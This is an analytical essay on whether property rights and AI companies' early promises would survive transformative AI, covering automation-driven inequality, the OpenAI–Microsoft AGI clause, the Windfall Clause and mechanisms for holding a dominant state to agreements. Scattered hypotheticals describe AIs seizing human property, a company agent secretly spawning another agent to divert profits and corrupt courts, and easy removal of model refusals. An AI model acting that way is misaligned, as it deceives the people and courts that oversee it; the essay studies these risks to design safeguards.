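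People who had enough property and kept it could live without wages or the government's generosity. Some kinds of property are riskier than others. A share gives its owner part of a company's profits, so it could become much more valuable. A bank deposit promises a fixed sum, and inflation can wipe out its value, as it did with the life insurance policy in German marks. Many state pensions come from taxes on current workers, so if wages collapsed, the government would have to find the money elsewhere.

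Trammell and Patel expect owning capital to matter far more than it does now. Today, a shortage of workers limits what extra capital can produce. A third hammer adds little when a person has only two hands, and a growing stock of tools makes workers more valuable. Once robots can do all the work, this limit disappears and almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel imagine the coefficient for income reaching 0.95 after full automation. The highest on record for any country is 0.63. Inequality could rise even further, because the rich tend to save more and get better returns. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own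 no shares, so even if property rights were fully respected after full automation, a large part of the population would have nothing to live on.

**The case that property would survive.** The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that humans should care less about whether robots share their values than about whether both live under the same law. He compares a future with vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree with few skills to sell needs the locals to respect her property, even if they don't share her opinions. Hanson thinks humans could be safe in the same way if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves. In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights stay secure.

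But it isn't obvious why the robots would want humans under the same law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* starts from a calculation in which a stronger party takes property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of what the owner would produce with it. Suppose a field is worth 100 to a machine, seizing it costs 10, and the human owner would produce only 5. The machine gains 85 more by taking the field than by leaving it with the owner. Law changes this result only if the thief also loses something else, such as trade with other machines.

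Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks the loss of trust after a seizure of property would do enormous further harm. He asks why the other 49 US states don't take everything in Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion, when they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. In his view, they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. He cites the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry and seized crops between 1918 and 1921 while the Russian economy collapsed.

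The United States took most of the land of the Native nations without destroying its own citizens' faith in property. People seem able to tolerate a great deal of theft if they are confident that they won't be next. *On Owning Galaxies* similarly argues that AI systems might respect each other's property while ignoring ours. Assadi answers in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that an AI might fear that its own property would be taken next. This is reasonable if newer systems keep making older ones obsolete, since today's strongest AI would soon be in the same position as humans. It is less convincing if the AIs can write a rule that protects obsolete machines but not people.

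*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property always depends on somebody's power to defend it. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. The post also describes a hypothetical chief executive of an AI company who has secretly made a superintelligent system loyal to himself, and argues that he probably wouldn't resign just because the board showed him its legal right to dismiss him. A clever enough AI might even take people's property without breaking the law, by persuading them to sign it away.

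The blogger Scott Alexander replied in the comments that an AI might keep following its developer's published rules, which require it to serve users and obey the law. Changing those rules secretly would take the help of many employees, and a chief executive who tried it would risk prison for little gain, since he is about to become extremely rich anyway. Money and property could then survive because nobody had the time or the power to replace them. Alexander treats this as one possibility among several. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he also considers that AI might change the world so much that ordinary property relations become meaningless.

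Hanson and Assadi give good reasons to expect property to survive a gradual change in which many firms, governments and AI systems depend on the same courts. Their argument is much weaker if one person or one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner would no longer need anyone's trust. Patel seems to accept part of this, since he writes in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that humanity's whole stake depends on existing laws, contracts and property rights surviving, and that AIs therefore need a reason to work within them.

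Owners could also lose out without any theft. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that humans would keep most of the gains in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start and there was no violence. He compares them to the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. An English duke could keep all his land while factory owners became richer and more influential than he was.

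Promises to owners can also conflict with promises to everyone else. Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive tax on capital, which Mowshowitz calls the "nice" way of not respecting private property. Shareholders might call the tax expropriation, but people who own no shares might have no income except what it funds.

Such a tax would also be hard to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment in the other. At a 5% return, she has twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade. At a 100% return, which Trammell and Patel think rapid automation might make possible, this takes less than a year. Governments could agree on a common rate, but a country that refused might attract so much capital that it outgrew the others and no longer had to fear their sanctions.

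## What has happened to AI companies' early agreements

A company can promise to share its gains from AI without waiting for a government to tax them. Several AI companies made promises about sharing gains or about safety when very powerful AI still looked distant. They have since changed some of the most important promises.

### The clause that AGI would have triggered

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Training large models turned out to need a great deal of computing power, and in 2019 Microsoft became a major investor. In return, Microsoft got a licence to OpenAI's technology, but its commercial rights would end if OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of the deal, which offered only "pre-AGI technologies".

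Unlike States A and B, which promised each other to keep sharing after one of them had won, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that their sharing would stop just as the technology became most valuable. OpenAI could therefore have kept the gains without breaking the agreement.

It was hard to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI because its charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is difficult to measure. According to a 2024 news report that Willison quotes, the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate all the profit that its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This test was easier to check than the charter's definition, but the companies might still have disagreed about it because it depended on what the systems could earn rather than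 what they had already earned.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would decide this too early. By then, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion that it couldn't easily take back, which left it in a similar position to the mining company in an obsolescing bargain.

OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI, but in 2025 Microsoft gained some leverage of its own. OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure, and Microsoft could block the change, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. By delaying it, Microsoft could also hold up OpenAI's funding. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring.

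OpenAI and Microsoft signed new terms in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel agreed, so a declaration would no longer cut it off from the technology. Verified AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, which could cost it a lot of money.

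These terms lasted six months. In early 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would buy large amounts of computing capacity based on Amazon's chips. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) says Microsoft hinted it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. In February Microsoft and OpenAI declared that their definition of AGI was unchanged, and in April they amended their agreement again.

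| | What Microsoft gained | What OpenAI gained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Rights to models and products through 2032, including after AGI; an outside check on any declaration of AGI; $250 billion in extra cloud sales; freedom to pursue AGI by itself | Microsoft's consent to the restructuring; freedom to buy computing power without offering Microsoft the business first; sole rights to its consumer hardware |
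| April 2026 | Revenue payments through 2030 whatever happens to the technology; no more payments of its own to OpenAI | Freedom to license its technology to others and to sell all its products through any cloud company; a cap on its total payments to Microsoft |

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of terms in April. Neither named the AGI clause, but they described OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and Directions on Microsoft take to mean that the clause is gone. They are probably right, although the announcement doesn't say what happened to Microsoft's access to research methods, which had also depended on AGI.

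According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the April deal was the second to narrow Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI had more bargaining power than before because Amazon was now an alternative source of money and computing. Yet OpenAI, the company that AGI would strengthen most, gave up its best legal way to stop paying Microsoft by agreeing to continue the payments even if AGI arrives. It apparently valued the freedom to work with Amazon immediately more than the right to stop paying after an event that nobody could date or define.

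The cap on payments partly makes up for this. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives Microsoft's share of revenue as 20%, but the companies have not disclosed the cap. If OpenAI had $100 billion left to pay before reaching the cap and revenue of $100 billion a year, it would pay Microsoft $20 billion a year for five years. If AGI raised its revenue to $1 trillion a year, it would reach the cap in six months and owe Microsoft no share of later revenue. Microsoft would now benefit from an extreme success mainly through its shares in OpenAI, about 27% of the company in October 2025.

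### The cap on investors' returns

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped its investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the investors' limits would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine joked about OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return and parting ways with them.

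OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to benefit all of humanity, a group that can't easily negotiate or sue. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In October 2024, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began reviewing OpenAI's proposal to end the nonprofit's control over the business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated.

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI said the group had "serious misconceptions" about the company. But under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control.

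OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with a stake now owns the same type of ordinary share, which rises in value with the company. McKay, in *OpenAI Completes Restructuring*, describes investors' returns as unlimited. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a *warrant*, a right to get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

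Whether this was a good trade for the Foundation depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the investors' capped claims added up to $1 trillion and came first (the real total is not public). The Foundation would then have done as follows, leaving out the warrant:

| Value of OpenAI | Foundation's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
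| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better with shares than under the cap if OpenAI is just a very valuable company, but much worse if OpenAI ends up with a large part of the world's wealth. The warrant reduces that shortfall by an amount OpenAI has not disclosed. The cap was meant for the second case, so the restructuring gave up most of the cap's purpose in exchange for money the Foundation could use sooner. Like the seabed treaty, the arrangement lost its strongest sharing term before there was a windfall to share.

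### What the attorneys general obtained

The conditions that Jennings set are mostly about control. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them, and the main ones are:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company keeps the nonprofit's mission. When its directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only that mission, and not shareholders' profits.
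- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other director of the nonprofit must also stay off it.
- The nonprofit gets access to the company's research, models and staff.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of major changes in how OpenAI governs itself.

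Bonta put his own conditions in a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). According to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, the agreement includes commitments about the use of charitable assets.

These conditions are stronger than an ordinary corporate pledge because two public officials obtained them in return for not opposing the deal, and could presumably go to court if OpenAI ignored them. Their main weakness is that the nonprofit has to supervise people who are mostly its own directors. OpenAI lists eight directors on the Foundation's board, seven of whom also sat on the company's board at first. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that critics thought the California deal had many gaps.

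The same overlap makes it harder to say who agreed to end the cap. The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously after taking advice from independent financial advisers, and Jennings hired her own advisers, so someone did consent on humanity's behalf. But OpenAI was short of capital at the time, and its investors were offering money only if it changed its structure.

### Promises with nobody on the other side

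OpenAI at least had to persuade Microsoft and two attorneys general. In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the AI company Anthropic promised the public that it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Nobody had given Anthropic anything in return, so nobody had an obvious right to sue if it changed its mind.

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. The new version relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports, and drops the promise to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

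Anthropic's promise had become hard to keep because its rivals were close behind, not because the company had become too strong to need it. The case is therefore more like the wartime submarine rule than the atomic partnership. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and influence while the danger continues elsewhere. A pledge by all the leading companies to pause together would avoid this problem, provided each could check on the others.

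In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on the safety of very advanced AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) says the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

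The accord could still be self-enforcing if each company expects a breach to lead to strict regulation or the loss of government contracts. It was only days old in early October 2026, so there is no record yet of companies keeping or breaking it.

### A promise to give away a windfall

O'Keefe helped to design a promise that a court could enforce. Under the *Windfall Clause*, an AI company signs a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The money goes to a separate organisation, which distributes it for the benefit of people around the world. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest a sliding scale that works like income tax:

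| Annual profit as a share of world output | Part of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. A company whose profit equaled 20% of world output would give away about a third of that profit.

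No technology company was close to this when the report came out. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% band partly so that a company would start making small payments before it owed large ones. The small payments would test the system, and a company that had paid for years would find it hard to claim it never meant to be bound.

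A company might sign because the promise costs little at first. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the proposal, gives the example of a company with a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. It puts the present cost at about $649 million, discounting future payments at roughly 10% a year. (Exactly 10% gives around $1 billion, so the paper presumably used a slightly higher rate.) The most generous corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million, so a signatory's expected cost is high for a charitable gift but not absurd.

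The low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors must act in their company's interests. Courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion, when the whole company had recently been worth about $100 million. Facebook's later rise in value would not by itself make the grant improper. By the same reasoning, directors may promise to give away a windfall that their company will probably never receive.

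Companies become less willing to sign the Windfall Clause as a windfall becomes more likely, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues saw the proposal as urgent. No leading AI company appears to have adopted it.

### When breaking the promise is cheaper

A company that owed $488 billion would have a strong reason to look for a way out. Performing the contract costs W, the amount owed. Breaking it costs roughly pD + L, where p is the chance of losing in court, D is the damages and L is the company's legal costs. Suppose the company spends $50 billion on lawyers and has an even chance of losing the full $488 billion. Breach would then cost it $294 billion on average, and it would save $194 billion by breaking its promise. Unless a court can award more than the original debt, the company does better by breaching whenever its chance of losing is below about 90%. (Damage to its reputation would change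 the sum, but possibly not by enough.)

If the profits have already arrived and the company refuses to pay, a court can calculate what it owes. The case is harder if the company acts before the profits arrive, for example by licensing its most promising system to an outside firm for a lump sum a few years before the system earns anything. English courts compensate a party only for losses that both sides could have seen were reasonably likely when they signed, and they ignore chances of gain they consider purely speculative. A judge might find it hard to believe that one company was about to earn more than 1% of world output, and so award very little.

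The judge could order the company to carry out its promise, a remedy called *specific performance*. But English courts rarely do this when they think money is an adequate substitute. They also won't do it for someone who gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent third party. The outside firm in the example might be such a party. Other common-law countries, including the United States, have broadly similar rules.

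The company could also far outspend the charity. A charity might spend $10 million on drafting the contract, while the company could rationally spend almost $488 billion, nearly 50,000 times as much, to escape a single year's payment. Courts have little experience with a gap this large. In the 1990s McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two activists in London, who had about £30,000 between them over ten years, a ratio of only a few hundred to one.

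This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The hundredth lawyer adds much less than the first, and after some point the result depends on the evidence and the judge. But a company that rich can also spend money outside the courtroom. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a signatory with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They do not claim that careful drafting can prevent this.

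### Can better drafting fix it?

Some ways for a company to avoid its commitment are fairly easy to block. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, so that moving money within the group would not change what it owes. Paying the profits out to shareholders first would generally be illegal, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays dividends.

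Selling the technology after it has become valuable doesn't help shareholders much either, because the sale price also counts as profit. Suppose an AI system is worth $2 trillion and the clause takes half. The shareholders keep $1 trillion if the company holds on to the system, but only $750 billion if it sells for $1.5 trillion. The clause is less effective against an early sale, when the price may be too low to trigger it.

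Other repairs address the weak remedies directly:

- The contract could let a panel of experts set the damages, since they might take the chance of a windfall more seriously than a judge would. But the company would try to appoint sceptics.
- Both sides could declare in the contract that a windfall is a realistic possibility, which would make it harder for the company to call the loss speculative later. An English court might strike this out as a *penalty*, a term that punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest.
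- The recipient could give something in return for the promise, which would at least make specific performance possible.
- The company could owe a special class of shares instead of cash. Courts are more willing to order someone to hand over a thing that money can't buy elsewhere.
- The company could have to give notice before it sells or licenses important technology. The recipient could then ask a court to stop the deal before an innocent buyer was involved.

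To make the legal fight more equal, O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the company should pay the recipient's lawyers and share with the recipient any AI system that would give the company an advantage in court. The notice requirement seems the most useful of these ideas because it lets a court act before the company uses the technology to become much richer.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) give a more optimistic reply in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their model, companies race to build transformative AI, spending more on safety slows a company down, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. The clause makes winning less important, so the leader can be more careful.

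In the model, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the next company and e is how bad losing to a rival would be compared with a disaster. If Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.8, the chance is 25%. If every company promises to give half of the prize to causes they dislike only a fifth as much as a disaster, the effective value of e falls to about 0.44 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45%. Despite the promise, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, and the runner-up's rises from 0.05 to about 0.23.

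Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw, even after learning who was ahead. This is a good reason to expect a leader to keep the clause during the race. Once the leader has won safely, however, it no longer needs to keep its rivals calm, and they acknowledge that the winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings.

### Breach or renegotiation?

The record so far suggests that early terms are more likely to be rewritten than to be broken and fought over in court, as the worry about remedies assumes. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the AGI clause twice by agreement, and neither seems to have argued that changed circumstances excused it from the contract. The nonprofit's board approved the end of OpenAI's cap, and the attorneys general did not object. Anthropic rewrote its own policy and needed nobody's consent to do so. None of these early terms ended in a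 proven breach, and the two that involved another party were renegotiated by consent, though OpenAI was under a lot of pressure to reach a deal.

A Windfall Clause could end in the same way. Suppose the company owes $488 billion and the recipient thinks it has only a 10% chance of collecting, which makes its claim worth about $49 billion. If the company offers $50 billion to cancel the debt, the recipient's directors might reasonably accept, without any court hearing the case. To prevent this, the contract could require an independent body to approve any change that reduces the payments. The two attorneys general played a similar role for OpenAI's nonprofit, but they chose to protect its control over the company and allowed the profit cap to be removed.

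These cases are also weak evidence of how a dominant company would act, because OpenAI still needed Microsoft's signature, SoftBank's money and the approval of two states.

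## Ways to hold a dominant party to its promise

Unlike OpenAI, a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not need anyone else's money or consent, so its rivals would have to gain some other leverage over it before it had that advantage.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A sharing agreement requires more than that promise, because A could leave B's borders and government alone and still keep every tonne of metal from the asteroids. But both promises face the same two problems.

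### Why a signal of good faith may not be enough

The **power shift problem** is that a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a state once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The **type shift problem** is that A's leaders may sign in good faith, but they may later be replaced, or the prospect of so much power may change what they want.

Patell and Guest show both problems with a simple game. State A promises restraint and accepts a loss, m, to make the promise believable. State B then decides whether to attack before A pulls ahead. In a war, each side loses c. If B waits, A becomes dominant. If A then keeps its promise, both sides end up at zero, but if A breaks it, B loses a larger amount, V. Breaking the promise gains A nothing if it is the restrained type and G if it is the aggressive type, but B can't tell which type it faces.

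There are four kinds of cost that A could accept:

- **Tying hands:** A pays only if it breaks the promise. A public pledge works this way if breaking it would damage A's reputation.
- **Sunk costs:** A pays immediately, whatever it does later.
- **Instalment costs:** A pays later, whatever it does. The upkeep of a military base abroad is an example.
- **Reducible costs:** A pays immediately but gets its money back if it keeps the promise, as with a deposit.

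Suppose dominance is worth 500 to an aggressive A, and the cost is 50. Once A is dominant, its choices look like this:

| Type of cost | A keeps its promise | A breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 0 | 450 |
| Sunk | −50 | 450 |
| Instalment | −50 | 450 |
| Reducible | 0 | 450 |

Sunk and instalment costs don't change A's incentives, because A pays them either way and still gains 500 by breaking its promise. They also don't show whether A is restrained or aggressive. If war would cost each side 20, a restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid it. An aggressive A would pay up to 520, because avoiding war also gives it the chance to gain 500 later. So an aggressive A will match any payment a restrained A would make.

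The other two kinds of cost make a breach less attractive, but they stop an aggressive A only if m is at least as large as G. In this example, a penalty of 50 would have to rise to 500. If G grows as AI improves, even 500 may not be enough by the time A decides whether to breach.

The type shift problem affects B's decision to wait. Suppose A is restrained today but has a probability p of becoming aggressive by the time it is dominant. B would lose V if it were exploited and c if it attacked. Its average loss from waiting is pV, so it waits only if p is no more than c/V. If V is 100 and c is 20, B will tolerate up to a 20% chance that A changes. If c is 80, it will tolerate up to an 80% chance. This limit applies only when the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive leader, because a large enough penalty would restrain any leader.

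No one seems likely to impose a penalty that large. Foreign governments could do little to a dominant state, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Patell and Guest think concern for its reputation would still give the United States some reason to keep its promise, since it might prefer being admired to being a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough.

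Small signals might still persuade B to wait if it is close to its limit, for example if it puts the chance that A is aggressive at 25% and its limit is 20%. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more control over decisions to start a war, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave.

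Such laws need careful drafting. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about a "significant armed conflict". It defined this as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and either lasted more than a week or was expected by the president to last that long. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so the bill would not have required the president to consult Congress about it.

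### Deposits, shields and switches

In an **escrow**, A hands valuable assets to a third party and loses them if it breaks the agreement. This lets B see a penalty that A might otherwise reduce. But if A gets the assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to break the agreement. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit that A can use but never gets back, such as AI chips in a country that A doesn't control. A would use the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach.

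The technology for this mostly exists, but it is hard to decide how large the deposit should be. Suppose A deposits assets worth 5% of its economy, and AI then makes that economy a hundred times larger. If the deposit has not grown, it is now worth only 0.05% of the economy. A could agree to keep adding to the deposit. A could also deposit things that AI can't make more of, such as historical artefacts, though a government would probably not value these above control of the world.

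A might also take its assets back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed a breach, so A would have to strike B and the host at the same time. But destroying them would mean provoking the strongest state in the world on B's behalf, and the host might be too afraid to do it.

A *foreclosure guarantee* takes away A's ability to break its promise instead of making a breach expensive. For example, A could build only AI systems that can't design weapons capable of disarming its rivals, or that refuse to do so even when A's government orders it. B would be completely safe if it could trust such a guarantee, but there are several obstacles:

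- Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can also remove its refusals cheaply.
- B would have to confirm that A's known systems have the restriction and that A has no secret systems without it.
- Ordinary research can produce dangerous inventions. An AI that never works on weapons might still discover a material that makes missile defence cheap.
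- AI systems help to build their successors, so each one would also have to refuse to build a successor without the restriction. If the restriction had a 95% chance of surviving each new generation, it would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

**Active shields**, which Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, apply the same approach to weapons. They can fire only in response to an attack. States already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, but those locks restrain individual officers, not the state.

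Active shields would reassure B only if they made up most of A's arsenal and B knew that A could not remove the locks or build replacements without them. The weapons would also have to recognise an attack even if A tried to fake one or B tried to hide one.

A weapon can determine its location more easily than who started a war, so Patell and Guest also consider missiles that disable themselves on entering the airspace of a rival, B. But missiles that always did this would not deter B from attacking. They would have to keep working in B's airspace if B attacked first, so they would again need a way to determine who had attacked first.

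**Automatic degradation** shuts down something A values, such as the power supply to its military data centres, if sensors detect that A has attacked. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. An automatic rule can still fail if it relies on governments to carry it out, a weakness that a physical switch would not have.

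A switch would need evidence that B couldn't forge, because otherwise B could shut down A's data centres by faking an attack. The larger the punishment, the more certain A would want to be that this could not happen. A could also build new data centres with no switch, so B would have to watch for those.

### Growing in step

Forethought hopes to avoid this situation by keeping either side from becoming dominant. In its first proposal, A and B **grow in balanced stages**, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. Small stages reduce what either side can gain by cheating. In the earlier example of retaliation, cheating brought A an extra 20 in the first year, and A complied if it valued next year at least half as much as this year. If the stages were small enough to cut that gain to 5, A would comply even if it valued next year a fifth as much as this year.

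Cold War arms control worked roughly this way. The two sides counted each other's missiles by satellite and later through inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both vulnerable. Similarly, A and B could each keep a way to disable the other's AI.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes several ways to keep the balance between A and B. They could cap their total computing power, share their best models, or use chips that stop working unless the other side keeps renewing a licence. A cap is the simplest, but the side with better algorithms would get more out of the same number of chips.

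The two sides would also want different deals. A country that expects to lead would rather promise only to leave its rivals' nuclear deterrents intact, because it could then keep most of the gains from AI. A country that expects to fall behind has reason to insist on an equal balance while it still has bargaining power.

Aarne and Petrie calculate that a deal could be stable even if AI poses only a modest danger. In a simplified version of their model, suppose keeping the deal is worth 1 to one party, A, winning a renewed race is worth 1.5, and both defeat and a catastrophe such as losing control of AI are worth nothing. If breaking the deal gives A a 75% chance of winning, barring a catastrophe, A keeps the deal as long as the race carries a risk of catastrophe of about 11% or more. If A is certain to win barring a catastrophe, the risk has to be at least about 33%. Once A has won safely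 and the danger has passed, A has no reason in this model to comply.

Forethought thinks balanced growth might be too fragile, because one party, A, could develop the decisive technology in secret. The other party, B, could not retaliate against small violations it had not detected, and by the time it discovered them, A might be too strong to punish.

Forethought's second proposal is for each side to build **AI systems that bind itself**. B could give control of its retaliation to an AI that would retaliate even when B's leaders no longer saw any point. Unlike the Soviet "dead hand", this system could answer a small violation with a small response. A could also install a system that would damage A's own economy if A broke the agreement. The weakness is that B has to trust A's account of what A's system does or find a way to inspect it, since the system might contain an instruction to stand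 down if A broke the agreement.

A and B could instead build **a joint enforcer**, an impartial military strong enough to deter either of them and controlled by AI systems that follow the agreement. Such a force has never been practical with human commanders, because any army strong enough to enforce the agreement would be an extremely valuable target for capture. Forethought thinks an AI-controlled force could be much harder to capture, since both sides would design the AI systems' motives and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to check.

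This claim depends on solving the same problem that makes foreclosure guarantees so difficult. Developers would have to give the system the right motives and then prove to two suspicious governments that they had succeeded. A single hidden flaw would be much more serious here than in a system that controls one side's data centres, because if A found the flaw first, A would gain control of the only force that could stop A.

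Finally, the two sides could **merge some of their functions** until neither could manage without the other. The early members of the European Union did this with trade and competition policy, partly to make war between them less likely. A and B might develop their most advanced AI in a single joint project.

Merging seems to rely least on new technology, but it took the European states decades, and A can stop depending on B. Advanced AI could help A rebuild at home whatever it had been getting from B. A joint AI project would be a better safeguard than joint factories because A would need the project's AI to replace anything else. This would still require that A be unable to copy the AI and leave.

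Forethought is unsure whether any of these measures would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because A and B could combine several of them. But it worries that leaders may find the most promising ones too strange to trust.

### Agents that refuse to help their own side cheat

A government can break a promise only if someone carries out the order. Today that is usually a human official, who might refuse or tell a journalist. If AI agents take over this work and obey every instruction, the government loses one of the few internal checks on its conduct.

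O'Keefe argues that early agreements would be more credible if AI agents had to obey the law. He imagines two AI companies, X and Y, that want to split their profits and adopt the same safety measures. X worries that Y will build an agent to make as much money as possible for Y's shareholders. The agent could secretly set up a second agent that earns money and sends cheques directly to the shareholders. Because none of the money would pass through Y, X would struggle to claim its share even if it found out. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts. X can foresee these risks, so it doesn't sign the agreement.

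O'Keefe would have both companies promise that every sufficiently advanced agent they train or use will follow the law. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would check the agents during development. The companies would instruct their agents to treat the agreement as binding on them, and would settle any ambiguity in favour of tighter restrictions. Neither company could use AI to gain an advantage in a legal dispute unless the other had equal access to it. Y's agent would then refuse to set up the secret business. O'Keefe claims only that X would have much more reason to sign such an agreement, not that it would be foolproof.

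A general duty to obey the law would cover agreements that nobody has written yet. Y may also accept this duty more readily than a restriction designed for X's benefit, because Y has its own reasons to want agents that don't commit fraud. These are reasons to check whether an AI will obey the law, even though an inspector who can tell that could presumably also tell whether the AI will harm X, which is what X really wants to know.

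A law-following agent would prevent open breach, but it would do little about the other ways an agreement can fail. It could lawfully help A withdraw with proper notice, bargain for a larger share or grow rich from something the treaty doesn't mention. Governments can also change their laws. An agent that followed American law could have helped the government open the Kiowa and Comanche reservation once Congress had approved this in 1900. To protect B, A's agents would have to follow the treaty even when A's legislature told them not to.

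Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider building AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for the systems of that time after a few years of serious research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A would have these more capable systems if it became dominant.

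### What a rival could check today

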